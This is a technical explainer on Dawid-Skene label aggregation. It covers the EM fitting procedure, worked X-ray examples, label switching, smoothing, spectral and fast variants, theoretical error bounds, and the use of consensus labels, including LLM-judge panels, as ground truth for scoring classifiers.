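# Dawid-Skene label aggregation and its use as ground truth for evaluating classifiers

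## Scoring a classifier when the right answers are unknown

Dawid-Skene label aggregation is a statistical method for combining the labels that several fallible annotators give to the same items. It uses only the pattern of agreement and disagreement among annotators to estimate how often each one errs and which label is most probably correct for each item. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979 for use on patient records. Machine learning researchers have since treated the inferred labels as the right answers and scored classifiers against them.

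They do so because the right answers are often unavailable. Nobody can visit Venus to check whether a bright smudge on a radar image is a volcano, and no laboratory test can measure how bored a student looks on a webcam. Researchers can instead collect opinions, several per item if they pay for them, and the classifier's score depends a good deal on how they turn those opinions into an answer key.

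### Items, annotators and scores

An item is one thing to label, such as an X-ray, a sentence or a patient record. An annotator is any source of labels for the answer key. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, counts sensors, laboratory tests and other classifiers as well as people. A system is a classifier whose quality someone wants to measure. Each item has, by assumption, one correct class, its true label, which nobody observes directly. The reference is the set of labels used to score the system, whatever their source.

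Suppose for a moment that someone does know the true labels of 100 chest X-rays. Twenty show pneumonia and eighty do not, so the class prior (the share of items in each true class) is 20% and 80%. A system sorts the X-rays like this:

| True label | System answers "pneumonia" | System answers "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (20) | 15 | 5 |
| Healthy (80) | 10 | 70 |

Accuracy is the share of all items that the system labels correctly (15 plus 70 out of 100, or 85%). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of actual positives, here the pneumonia cases, that it labels positive (15 of 20, or 75%). Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it labels negative (70 of 80, or 87.5%). Precision is the share of its positive labels that are correct (15 of 25, or 60%). Accuracy alone can mislead when one class is rare. A system that labeled every X-ray healthy would be 80% accurate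 here but would find no pneumonia cases.

Calculating these figures requires correct answers. If the reference may contain mistakes, the same calculation gives only apparent accuracy, the share of items on which the system matches the reference. True accuracy, the share on which it matches the true label, stays unknown.

### Majority vote and its weakness

The simplest way to build a reference from several opinions is majority vote, which makes the class with the most votes the consensus label. If three annotators each get 80% of items right on a two-class task, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

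Majority vote can do badly when annotators differ in skill, because it counts a careless annotator's vote as much as an expert's. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, majority vote gets about 82% of items right. Using only the expert's labels would be more accurate, but without true labels nobody knows which annotator is the expert.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), describe a case in which the majority is probably wrong. Two annotators label an item as class 1, and a third labels it as class 2. But only 20% of all items belong to class 1, and the first two annotators mislabel 40% and 30% of class 2 items as class 1. The third mislabels only 10% of class 1 items as class 2. The probability that the item belongs to class 1 is therefore 0.11. This probability, calculated from the item's labels and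 the annotators' error rates, is called the item's posterior. The example takes the error rates as given, but the Dawid-Skene model has to estimate them. It estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, which is a table giving the probability of each answer for each true class.

The advantage of Dawid-Skene over majority vote depends on the annotators. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve artificial annotators: five experts, five mediocre ones and two who were wrong at least half the time. Each of 1,500 items received three, five or seven votes. Dawid-Skene recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote did, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more often when the two bad annotators were left out. However, the simulation favored Dawid-Skene by drawing every vote independently, as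 the model assumes.

### Patient records and volcanoes on Venus

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed the original, medical version of this problem, in which several clinicians record conflicting observations of the same patient. They showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates even when the patient's true response is unavailable. If the true responses were known, each clinician's errors could simply be counted. Because they are not, the method, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", starts from a rough guess. It then alternates between estimating the error rates from the probable true responses and estimating the probable true responses from the error rates, until the estimates settle.

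Dawid and Skene's example data cover 45 patients. Anaesthetists read a standard form for each patient and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated the whole set three times, several weeks apart. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) uses these data to demonstrate a software package.

Measures of agreement already existed, and Skene co-wrote a study that used one, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980). Ten anaesthetists judged from the data of 200 patients whether each patient was fit for an elective operation, and the study measured their agreement with a kappa statistic, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. But agreement does not show who is right. Passonneau and Carpenter give the extreme case of two annotators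 who always answer wrongly on a two-class task and so agree 100% of the time, even after the correction for chance.

Unlike Dawid and Skene, Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues had a classifier to evaluate in *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images* (1994). The Magellan spacecraft had sent back more than 30,000 radar images of Venus, showing perhaps a million small volcanoes, and by one estimate a planetary geologist would have needed about ten years to mark them all by hand. The team was developing software for the job and needed to know how good it was. But geologists produced different lists of volcanoes for the same image, and even a single geologist's list could change over time.

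Four geologists labelled four images, which gave 269 candidate volcanoes, and sorted the candidates into five types, from unmistakable to showing no volcano-like features. Smyth and colleagues fitted the Dawid-Skene model to these labels, and it gave more weight to the two cautious geologists than to the two who marked volcanoes freely. They then scored each geologist against a reference built from the other three geologists' labels, so that no geologist's own labels affected their score. They scored the classifier against a reference built from all four geologists' labels.

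Each entry in the reference was a probability, so the estimated labels were not simply "treated as if correct", as Su describes them. Marking a spot with a 0.6 chance of being a volcano counted as 0.6 of a detection and 0.4 of a false alarm. For comparison, the team also used a list that two geologists had agreed on, and counted every entry as a certain volcano. This overstated the performance of both the geologists and the software. Measured performance was lower when the scoring used the probabilities, and at low false-alarm rates it fell further for the software than for the geologists. Much of the later work has kept the inferred labels but dropped the probabilities.

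### Two uses of a consensus

Consensus labels are now used to evaluate classifiers in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, annotators label the items, and their consensus becomes the reference for scoring a system that took no part in the labelling. In the second, the systems under test are the annotators. Researchers combine the systems' outputs into consensus labels and score each system by its agreement with them.

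*DAiSEE* (Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2016) is an older but typical example of the outside-system case. It contains 9,068 ten-second webcam clips of students watching videos. Crowd workers rated each clip for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration on four levels. Psychologists labelled 1,157 clips as a gold sample, a small set of items with labels from a more trustworthy source, and the researchers used it to remove unreliable crowd workers. They then ran Dawid-Skene on the remaining votes and took the result as ground truth. Consensus labels used as the reference in this way, as if they were known to be correct, are pseudo-gold.

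The pseudo-gold labels matched the psychologists' labels on 70% of the videos in the gold sample. The best classifier in the main comparison scored 57.9% on engagement, but that score is hard to interpret when the answer key differs from the psychologists' labels so often. The 70% may also overstate the agreement, because the same gold sample had already been used to remove annotators who disagreed with it.

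ImageNet ReaL is more careful work, though its reference labels come only partly from Dawid-Skene. ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and its original labels allow only one class per picture, even when several objects are in view. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) reassessed the 50,000 validation images. Image classifiers proposed candidate labels, five human raters judged whether each candidate was present, and Dawid-Skene combined their judgments to decide whether to keep it. For animals, which lay raters often cannot tell apart, the original label counted as a sixth judgment. Dawid-Skene did slightly better than majority vote when both were compared with labels from computer-vision experts.

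However, the raters saw only 24,889 of the images, about half, because Beyer and colleagues kept the old label wherever all the classifiers agreed with it. Some of the classifiers that proposed candidate labels were also later graded against the new labels, so they influenced the options the raters saw, although they did not vote on them.

The practice continues in *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can reason about the mental states of people in a conversation. It takes its "true task labels" from Dawid-Skene aggregation. It also filters the items, keeping 83% in one task and 54% in another, where annotators agreed less. Specialists scored almost perfectly on the remaining items. Filtering probably makes the labels more trustworthy, but scores then measure performance only on cases where people could agree.

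Language models increasingly act as annotators, rating summaries or translations produced by other systems. Researchers often use a panel of these judges because any single one has biases, such as a preference for its own output. Each summary or translation is then an item, and the panel's combined rating is its consensus label. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared ways of combining ratings from a five-judge panel by measuring their rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 means the same order. On 1,600 news summaries, the plain average reached 0.521 and Dawid-Skene 0.555. With only 50 summaries to learn from, they reached 0.526 and 0.529. Learning which judges to trust helps when there are enough items, but at these correlations the panel's ratings still only roughly match human ratings.

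A more basic difficulty in checking such a panel is that the specialised tasks for which people would actually want it have no gold ranking to check against. *CoEval* (2026) ranks language models for tasks without labelled data, and its rankings held up on question-answering tasks, but those tasks had known answers.

In some schemes, the models being evaluated also supply the judgments used to score them. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), every model answers each question and then ranks all the anonymised answers, including its own. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) uses a simpler scheme with ordinary class labels. Eleven language models labelled 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. The majority vote served as the ground truth, and each model was scored by how often it agreed with that vote. De-Marcos and colleagues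 preferred majority vote to Dawid-Skene, citing earlier comparisons in which simple voting did better with ten to twenty fairly good annotators.

All four datasets already had human labels, so the models' scores against the consensus can be compared with their scores against those labels. On AG News, a set of news stories on four topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash came tenth of eleven models against the consensus, with 93.6%, but first against the dataset's own labels, with 91.3%. Grok 4.1 Fast came first against the consensus, with 97.4%, and sixth against the dataset's labels, with 86.2%. The consensus itself matched those labels on 87.4% of stories. Three of the models used to build it matched them more often, even though the eleven models agreed with one another very well. De-Marcos and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's labels also contain mistakes, so both references are imperfect. The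 ranking doesn't always change this much. On a dataset of scientific citations, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first by both measures.

Dawid-Skene can replace the vote here too. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) used a simplified version to estimate the reliability of nine small language models from their own answers, and weighted the answers by those estimates. In their invented example, three of five models favour the wrong answer, but the weighting overrides that majority. On 1,560 real questions, the weighted answer was right 76.9% of the time, two percentage points better than the best single model. Their main aim was better answers, but the reliability estimates could easily be mistaken for a ranking of the models. Rozza and colleagues caution that these are reliabilities "according to this model", which need not equal a language model's true chance of being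 right.

### How an annotator's mistake reaches a ranking

Annotators' mistakes can be reduced or amplified at each stage between labeling and a published ranking. If one annotator mislabels an item and the others label it correctly, the consensus label is usually still correct. If several annotators make the same mistake, or the fitted model gives too much weight to an annotator who is wrong, the mistake enters the reference labels. A classifier is then marked right when it repeats the mistake and wrong when it gives the true label. If this changes every classifier's score by the same amount, the ranking is still correct even though the scores are wrong.

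Errors in the reference can affect two classifiers differently. The system in the earlier example labelled 85 of the 100 X-rays correctly and missed five cases of pneumonia. If the annotators also overlooked four of those five, perhaps because the signs were faint, the consensus would record them as healthy. The system would then match the reference on 89 X-rays, and its sensitivity would appear to be 15 of 16, or 94%, instead of the true 75%. A second system that labelled 91 X-rays correctly, including those four, would match the reference on only 87, because its correct labels for the four would count as errors. Four wrong reference labels in a hundred would therefore turn the second system's true lead of six points into a deficit of two.

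## The Dawid-Skene model and how it is fitted

When some annotators miss a case of pneumonia, whether it is recorded as pneumonia in the reference labels depends on how much weight those annotators get. Dawid-Skene derives the weights from a simple model of how annotators produce labels. Fitting the model means finding the class prior and annotator error rates that make the collected labels most probable.

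The Dawid-Skene model assumes that labels are generated in two steps. First, each item's true class is drawn at random from the class prior. Then each annotator who labels the item draws an answer from the row of their confusion matrix for that class. If an annotator's pneumonia row is 0.7 "pneumonia" and 0.3 "healthy", they have a 30% chance of mislabeling any X-ray with pneumonia, whether the shadow on the lung is faint or obvious. That chance is also the same whether or not a colleague mislabeled the same X-ray. Statisticians call this last property conditional independence, meaning that once the true class is known, one annotator's errors don't help predict another's.

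*Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) defends the assumption that workers' errors are independent given the true label. It argues that in online crowdsourcing, workers usually don't know each other and can't see each other's answers. This rules out copying, but workers can still make the same mistake when an item is hard to judge, such as an image with a faint shadow.

### The likelihood

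Write $\pi_k$ for the share of items in class $k$, and $\theta_{jkl}$ for the probability that annotator $j$ answers $l$ when the true class is $k$. Let $n_{ijl}$ be the number of times annotator $j$ gave label $l$ to item $i$. If item $i$ belonged to class $k$, the probability of its labels would be the product of the matching entries of $\theta$. Nobody knows the class, so the formula adds up the possibilities, each weighted by its prior, and then multiplies across items:

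$$L(\pi,\theta)=\prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \prod_l \theta_{jkl}^{\,n_{ijl}}$$

This is the likelihood, the probability of the collected labels for given values of $\pi$ and $\theta$. Dawid and Skene estimate $\pi$ and $\theta$ by maximizing it.

The exponent handles missing and repeated labels. If an annotator never labelled an item, all the counts for that pair are zero and the factor is 1, so the missing label has no effect. This is harmless only if the gaps are unrelated to the answers, which isn't the case when an annotator skips X-rays that look healthy. Repeated labels count more than once, so the anaesthetist who rated every patient three times contributes three factors per patient. The formula treats these ratings as independent draws given the patient's true class. If the anaesthetist remembered the earlier rating, or misread the same line of the form each time, the three labels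 hold less information than three independent ones would.

A product of hundreds of probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so software usually works with logarithms. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, from the user's guide to the statistical programming language Stan, gives the log version and working code.

The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of classes. Each annotator has 2 free error rates with two classes, 12 with four and 56 with eight.

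### Expectation-maximization

The alternation described earlier, between error rates and probable true labels, is called expectation-maximization, or EM. It runs like this:

1. Start from majority vote. Give each item probability 1 for the winning class and 0 for the others, breaking ties at random.
2. Re-estimate the class prior and the confusion matrices by counting, with each item counted towards each class in proportion to its current probability $q_{ik}$. This is the M-step:

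$$\pi_k=\frac{1}{I}\sum_i q_{ik}, \qquad \theta_{jkl}=\frac{\sum_i q_{ik}\,n_{ijl}}{\sum_{l'}\sum_i q_{ik}\,n_{ijl'}}$$

3. Recompute each item's posterior from the new estimates, scaling so that the probabilities for an item sum to 1. This is the E-step:

$$q_{ik}\propto \pi_k \prod_j \prod_l \theta_{jkl}^{\,n_{ijl}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates barely move.

Here $I$ is the number of items. No round of EM can lower the likelihood, but the maximum it reaches may be local rather than global.

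Take ten X-rays and three annotators, A, B and C, where "+" means pneumonia and "−" means healthy.

| X-rays | A | B | C | Majority vote | Posterior for pneumonia after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | 0.98 |
| 2, 3 | + | + | − | + | 0.88 |
| 4, 5 | + | − | + | + | 0.88 |
| 6 | + | − | − | − | 0.56 |
| 7 | − | + | − | − | 0 |
| 8 | − | − | + | − | 0 |
| 9, 10 | − | − | − | − | 0 |

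Majority vote labels X-rays 1 to 5 positive and 6 to 10 negative, so the first estimate of the class prior is 0.5 for each class. A agreed with the majority on all five positives and four of the five negatives, which gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.8. B agreed on three of the five positives and four of the five negatives, which gives a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8. C's figures are the same as B's.

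Only A called X-ray 6 positive. If it shows pneumonia, the prior times the probability of its labels is 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. If it is healthy, the product is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. The posterior for pneumonia is therefore 0.08 / 0.144, or 0.56, so one round reverses the majority vote. By these estimates, B and C often miss pneumonia, so their negatives are weak evidence against A's positive.

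The next M-step counts X-ray 6 as 0.56 of a positive and 0.44 of a negative. A's specificity rises slightly to 0.81, because X-ray 6 now counts only partly against A. The sensitivities of B and C drop to 0.54. The posterior for X-ray 6 rises to 0.67 in the second round, 0.71 in the third and about 0.83 by the tenth, and converges to 1. In the limit, A's estimated error rates are zero and the consensus labels are the same as A's labels. Ten X-rays with no answer key are weak evidence for that conclusion, and nothing in the procedure flags this.

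Convergence this slow makes it hard to decide when to stop. Sinha and colleagues would ideally have stopped once the answer key no longer changed, but on DAiSEE, the webcam data described earlier, the ordinary algorithm was still changing it after 100 rounds. They instead stopped when the class prior changed by less than 0.0001 between rounds, and ignored changes in the confusion matrices because those fluctuate.

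### The posterior as a weighted vote

With two classes, the E-step turns out to be a vote. Taking logarithms of the odds changes the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{q_+}{q_-}=\log\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-}+\sum_{j\ \text{says}\ +}\log\frac{\text{sens}_j}{1-\text{spec}_j}-\sum_{j\ \text{says}\ -}\log\frac{\text{spec}_j}{1-\text{sens}_j}$$

The total starts at a value set by the class prior, which favors the more common class. Each annotator's vote then adds or subtracts a weight, and the sign of the total determines the item's label.

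Suppose three annotators have accuracies of 0.95, 0.65 and 0.65, the same for both classes, and the two classes are equally common. An annotator with accuracy $p$ has a weight of $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is 2.94 for the best annotator and 0.62 for each of the others. If the best annotator answers positive and the others answer negative, the log-odds of positive are 2.94 − 0.62 − 0.62, or about 1.71. The odds are therefore 5.5 to 1, and the posterior for positive is about 0.85, despite the majority's answer. Outvoting the best annotator would take five of the weaker ones. If only one item in ten were positive, the same three labels would give a posterior of 0.38 for positive, so the more probable label would be negative, in agreement with the majority.

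An annotator's positive and negative answers have different weights when sensitivity and specificity differ, as they usually do. For example, if a cautious radiologist catches half of all pneumonia cases but raises a false alarm on only 5% of healthy patients, a positive answer adds 2.30 to the log-odds of pneumonia, while a negative answer subtracts only 0.64. Passonneau and Carpenter consider this the main difference from ordinary weighted voting. It lets the model correct for bias as well as carelessness, so an annotator with low accuracy can still be useful if the errors run in a consistent direction.

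An annotator who answers "positive" 90% of the time regardless of the item has a sensitivity and a false alarm rate of 0.9. The ratio is then 1 and the weight is zero, so this annotator's labels drop out of the sum. Annotators who are wrong more often than chance get a negative weight, which means their labels count as evidence for the opposite class, and on a two-class task an annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right.

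### Which class is which

Reading an annotator's answers backwards works only if the fit has the classes the right way round, and we can't use the likelihood to check that. Swapping the two class priors and the two rows of every confusion matrix leaves the likelihood unchanged, because the sum over classes has the same terms in a different order. In the example of the ten X-rays, starting EM from the reverse of the majority vote would produce the same rounds with the classes swapped, and end at a fit with the same likelihood in which A is wrong about every patient. Statisticians call this label switching. With four classes, there are 24 ways to name them that all give the same likelihood.

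In practice, majority vote usually picks the sensible version by matching each class to the label that most annotators used for it. Formal methods use a similar idea. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, fit a two-class model, compute the annotators' average estimated accuracy and flip every label if that average is below one half. All such rules assume that annotators are right more often than wrong, on average, which the labels alone can't confirm. Passonneau and Carpenter note that if too many annotators are adversarial, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". A few items from a gold sample would usually show which version is right.

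### Where the climb begins

Mirror-image fits are harmless once someone has named the classes, but different starting points can also lead to fits that disagree about the items themselves. If EM starts from B's labels for the ten X-rays instead of the majority vote, it stops at once. The resulting fit estimates that B makes no errors, labels X-ray 7 positive, and changes X-rays 4, 5 and 6 to healthy.

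The two fits have equal likelihoods. An outsider would probably prefer the one in which A is reliable, because the one in which B is reliable makes C worse than chance, with a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.5. But that preference depends on a belief about how competent annotators tend to be. People usually run EM from several starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood, but here that would produce a tie. Exact ties are rare in larger data sets, but EM can easily get stuck at a local maximum with a lower likelihood than the best fit.

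EM fails if it starts with equal probabilities for all classes on every item. Every row of an annotator's confusion matrix then comes out the same, so the labels carry no information, the posteriors stay equal and EM makes no progress. This start is a saddle point, where the likelihood is flat but not at a maximum. Sinha and colleagues, who credit the warning to Dawid and Skene, start from majority vote for this reason.

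Estimates of exactly 0 or 1 cause a different problem, because EM can't change them in later rounds. A's estimated sensitivity was 1 after the first count, so any X-ray that A called negative got a posterior probability of pneumonia of exactly 0, whatever B and C said. Such an X-ray can never count as a case that A missed, so A's sensitivity stays at 1 in every later round. Gao and Zhou avoid this by keeping each annotator's estimated accuracy a small distance from 0 and 1 while EM runs. They also prove that if the annotators' real accuracies are not extreme, this adjusted version and ordinary EM will very probably give identical results, which may be why ordinary EM behaves well on typical crowds.

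### Smoothing and annotators with few labels

Smoothing deals with the same problem more gently by adding a few imaginary labels to each annotator's counts before computing the error rates. In the X-ray example, adding one imaginary label to every cell of every confusion matrix lowers A's sensitivity from 1 to 6/7. X-ray 7, which only B called positive, then has a posterior of 0.19 after the first round instead of 0, so A's estimated sensitivity can still change in later rounds. X-ray 6's posterior moves from 0.56 to 0.52.

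The effect is greatest for annotators who have labelled very little, who are common in crowdsourcing. If someone labels two pneumonia cases, both correctly, their raw sensitivity is 100%, so their answering "healthy" on any other X-ray rules out pneumonia, whatever the other annotators answer. If someone never sees a pneumonia case, their sensitivity is undefined because the estimate is zero divided by zero.

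In Bayesian terms, the imaginary labels are a prior distribution, usually a Dirichlet distribution, over each row of the confusion matrix. For two classes, Stan's guide suggests a prior equivalent to six imaginary labels per true class, five right and one wrong. The annotator with two correct answers then has an estimated sensitivity of 7/8, or 87.5%. An annotator with 200 correct answers out of 200 has 205/206, or 99.5%, because the real labels far outnumber the imaginary ones. Passonneau and Carpenter used much lighter smoothing on their word-sense data, adding only a fraction of a label. With completely flat priors, the most probable fit is the same as Dawid and Skene's original estimate.

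A prior weighted towards correct answers also helps with label switching, since it makes the mirror-image fit less probable. It gives too little weight to an expert who has labelled only three items and too much to a saboteur who has labelled as few, but for most crowds the benefits seem to outweigh this.

### Spectral initialization

Majority vote is a natural starting point for EM, but it is hard to prove anything about where EM goes from there. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) designed a starting point with a guarantee. They split the annotators into three groups and average the labels within each group, giving every item three sets of scores. They then cross-tabulate the scores for pairs of groups and for all three together.

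Under the model, the groups err independently once the true class is fixed. Each table is therefore a sum with one term per class, and each term depends only on that class's share of the items and on the groups' average answers for it. The job is to recover the terms from the sum. A two-way table alone can be split up in many ways, but under mild conditions the three-way table has only one solution, apart from the order of the classes. The method uses the two-way tables to rescale the three-way table so that its terms become perpendicular, extracts them one at a time by repeated multiplication, and undoes the rescaling. (The name "spectral" comes from the eigenvectors involved.)

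The terms come out in arbitrary order, which is label switching again. Zhang and colleagues resolve this by naming each class after the answer the group gives most often for it. Finally, they cross-tabulate each annotator's labels with another group's averages and solve linear equations for that annotator's confusion matrix. EM starts from those matrices.

They tested the method on five real data sets with known answers. The table gives the percentage of items with a wrong consensus label.

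| Task | Items | Classes | Dawid-Skene, spectral start | Dawid-Skene, majority start | Majority vote alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 2 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 24.1 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 800 | 2 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| Document quality | 19,033 | 2 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 34.9 |
| Dog breeds | 807 | 4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| Relevance of web search results | 2,665 | 5 | 15.9 | 15.7 | 26.9 |

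The spectral start makes little difference on these tasks. Its largest gain, on the bird photographs, is about one more photograph labeled correctly. Running EM at all matters far more, since it beats plain majority vote on every task, by more than ten percentage points on two of them. In simulations the two starts also reached nearly identical error rates, though the spectral one needed fewer rounds. Starting EM from majority vote is probably good enough for most practical work. Even a well-fitted consensus can be wrong three times in ten, as it was on the document task.

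### Fast Dawid-Skene

Sinha and colleagues wanted to aggregate votes in real time, for example when users flag harmful posts, so they changed one step of EM. After each E-step, their Fast Dawid-Skene algorithm gives every item probability 1 for its most probable class and 0 for the rest. In the ten X-rays, the first round gives X-ray 6 a probability of 0.56, the algorithm rounds that up to 1, and the second round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. Ordinary EM was still moving towards the same labels after ten rounds.

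Each round never lowers a version of the likelihood that treats the current answer key as known. There are only finitely many answer keys, so the process must converge. On seven real data sets, it ran 2.7 to 7.8 times faster than the ordinary algorithm. Accuracy was mostly similar, though lower than ordinary Dawid-Skene's on LabelMe, an eight-class image task with at most three annotators per image.

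The fast version ended with a lower ordinary likelihood than ordinary EM on all seven data sets. Sinha and colleagues therefore tried a hybrid that starts with ordinary EM and switches to the fast version once the class prior has nearly settled. The hybrid's likelihood almost matched that of ordinary EM, but the fast version was still more accurate on some of the data sets, so a higher likelihood evidently doesn't guarantee more accurate labels. In a further test on data where an item could have several correct labels, the fast version got 94.1% right and ordinary EM got 88.7%.

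When the labels will serve as a reference, rounding causes problems that accuracy figures don't reveal. Items with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.98 both enter the next count as certain. Annotators then get full credit for agreeing with labels that their own votes helped decide, so their estimated accuracies tend to be too high. The final labels also lack the probabilities that Smyth and colleagues used to score their volcano detector. One more ordinary E-step would produce probabilities, but they would be based on the inflated accuracies. The ordinary algorithm is the safer choice when labels aren't needed in real time.

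### What more labels can achieve

Collecting more labels can mean labelling more items or using more annotators per item, and these have different effects. More items improve the model's estimates of the annotators. Zhang and colleagues prove that, given a good initial estimate, the squared error in each row of an annotator's confusion matrix shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of items of that class the annotator has labelled. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

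But even with perfect knowledge of the annotators, individual labels remain uncertain. With two equally common classes and the earlier three annotators, who were each right 80% of the time, no method can improve on the 10% error, however many items they label. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that below a certain number of annotators, every method mislabels some fixed fraction of the items. That number depends on how differently the annotators respond to the two classes they find hardest to tell apart.

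With enough annotators and items, a spectral start followed by a single round of EM labels every item correctly with high probability. The number of items required by the proof grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, and with the inverse thirteenth power of a quantity that measures how well the groups' answers separate the classes. For two equally common classes and groups that are right 80% of the time, that quantity is at most 0.18, and 0.18 to the power of minus 13 is nearly five billion. The theorem therefore shows that the method works with enough data, but it doesn't help in planning a data set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the requirement could be reduced, and the method did well in their experiments with a few hundred items.

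Gao and Zhou give a more readable result for the simplified two-class case in which each annotator has a single accuracy $p$ and labels every item. Let $\bar\nu$ be the average of $(2p-1)^2$ across annotators, which is 0 if they all guess at random and 1 if they are all always right. With $n$ annotators, a good starting point for EM and a far larger number of items, the average labelling error is at most $e^{-n\bar\nu/2}$. If every annotator is right 80% of the time, $\bar\nu$ is 0.36 and the bound is 2.7% for 20 annotators and less than 0.1% for 40. Their method of starting EM fails when the two classes are equally common, because an annotator's overall rate of positive answers then does not depend on their accuracy.

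For two-class labels, EM may be unnecessary. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) presents a simpler method that does not use EM, matches the theoretical limit on error and performs well in numerical tests.

The theory also shows when majority vote fails. By Gao and Zhou's analysis, if 100 of 10,000 annotators are perfect and the rest guess, the vote is wrong about 16% of the time, and with far fewer experts it is little better than chance. Dawid-Skene can identify the experts from their agreement with one another, which makes its error close to zero.

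All of this assumes that the model is true. Gao and Zhou also describe a case, credited to Nihar Shah, where it isn't. Items come in two types, one common and one rare. Half the annotators are right 80% of the time on the common type and guess on the rare type, and the other half are the reverse. Dawid-Skene fits only one set of error rates per annotator. Those rates depend mostly on the common items, so the model gives most of the weight to the annotators who are good at those, even on the rare items, where they are guessing. Majority vote counts everyone equally, so the guesses roughly cancel and the annotators who are good at each type determine its labels. As the number of annotators grows, majority vote's error falls exponentially on both types, while Dawid-Skene can still mislabel a substantial share of the rare items.

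## Variants that change the assumptions about annotators and items

Dawid-Skene fails on Shah's example because it assumes that each annotator has the same error rates on every item. Some later models relax that assumption. Others use fewer parameters per annotator, because many annotators supply too few labels to estimate a full confusion matrix. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) used data from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players label how phrases in a text refer to things. The median player labelled 13 phrases, while a confusion matrix for the four classes has 12 free error rates.

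### One accuracy per annotator

The simplest variant replaces the matrix with a single number, $p_j$, the chance that annotator $j$ is right. It spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong answers. With $K$ classes,

$$P(\text{answer } l \mid \text{true class } k)=\begin{cases}p_j & \text{if } l=k\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-p_j}{K-1} & \text{if } l\neq k\end{cases}$$

Some variants describe each annotator by a single number, the probability of giving the correct label. Thirteen labels from an annotator are enough for a rough estimate of it. Such a model also works when the options change from item to item, as when annotators choose which sense of a word fits a sentence, because it represents only whether each label is right or wrong. Sheshadri and Lease's *SQUARE* (2013), a benchmark of aggregation methods, includes a model of this kind called ZenCrowd.

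A model with only one accuracy per annotator can't correct for bias. The cautious radiologist from the previous section, who catches half of all pneumonia cases and rarely raises a false alarm, is right 72.5% of the time if the classes are equally common. Such a model would give both of this radiologist's answers a weight of 0.97, instead of 2.30 for a positive and 0.64 for a negative.

### Pooling annotators

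A pooled model keeps the confusion matrix but gives everyone the same one. Hierarchical models are a compromise between this and Dawid-Skene. They let annotators differ, but treat them as members of one population:

$$s_{jkl}\sim \text{Normal}(m_{kl},\,v_{kl}^2), \qquad \theta_{jkl}=\frac{e^{s_{jkl}}}{\sum_{l'}e^{s_{jkl'}}}$$

The second formula turns annotator $j$'s scores into a row of error rates. The fit estimates the average score $m_{kl}$ and the spread $v_{kl}$ across all annotators, along with the other parameters. If the spread is near zero, all annotators get nearly the same matrix, and if it is large, each annotator's matrix depends mostly on their own labels.

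The effect is like smoothing with imaginary labels, where the number of labels to add and the share that are correct are estimated from the whole crowd. This helps most with annotators who have labelled few items, provided that they resemble the rest of the crowd.

### Guessing and knowing

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, had a particular kind of bad annotator in mind, the crowd worker who clicks through a task to get paid. In their model, annotator $j$ gives the true label with probability $t_j$ and otherwise guesses, choosing label $l$ with probability $g_{jl}$ whatever the item:

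$$P(\text{answer } l \mid \text{true class } k)=t_j\,[l=k]+(1-t_j)\,g_{jl}$$

The bracket equals 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. With four classes, this requires 4 free parameters per annotator instead of 12.

With two classes, MACE has as many parameters per annotator as Dawid-Skene and can match any annotator who does better than chance. It models the cautious radiologist as knowing the answer 45% of the time and otherwise guessing "healthy" in 91% of cases. This is an odd way to describe a careful doctor, but it gives the right sensitivity and specificity. MACE can't represent an annotator who is worse than chance, so it can't infer the correct labels by reversing a saboteur's answers.

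With more than two classes, MACE can't represent which classes an annotator tends to confuse, because it assumes that an annotator's guess doesn't depend on the true class. Dawid-Skene estimated that one good Phrase Detectives player mislabelled 21% of phrases describing a property as new mentions, but only 6% of phrases referring back to something already mentioned. MACE has to use the same rate for both.

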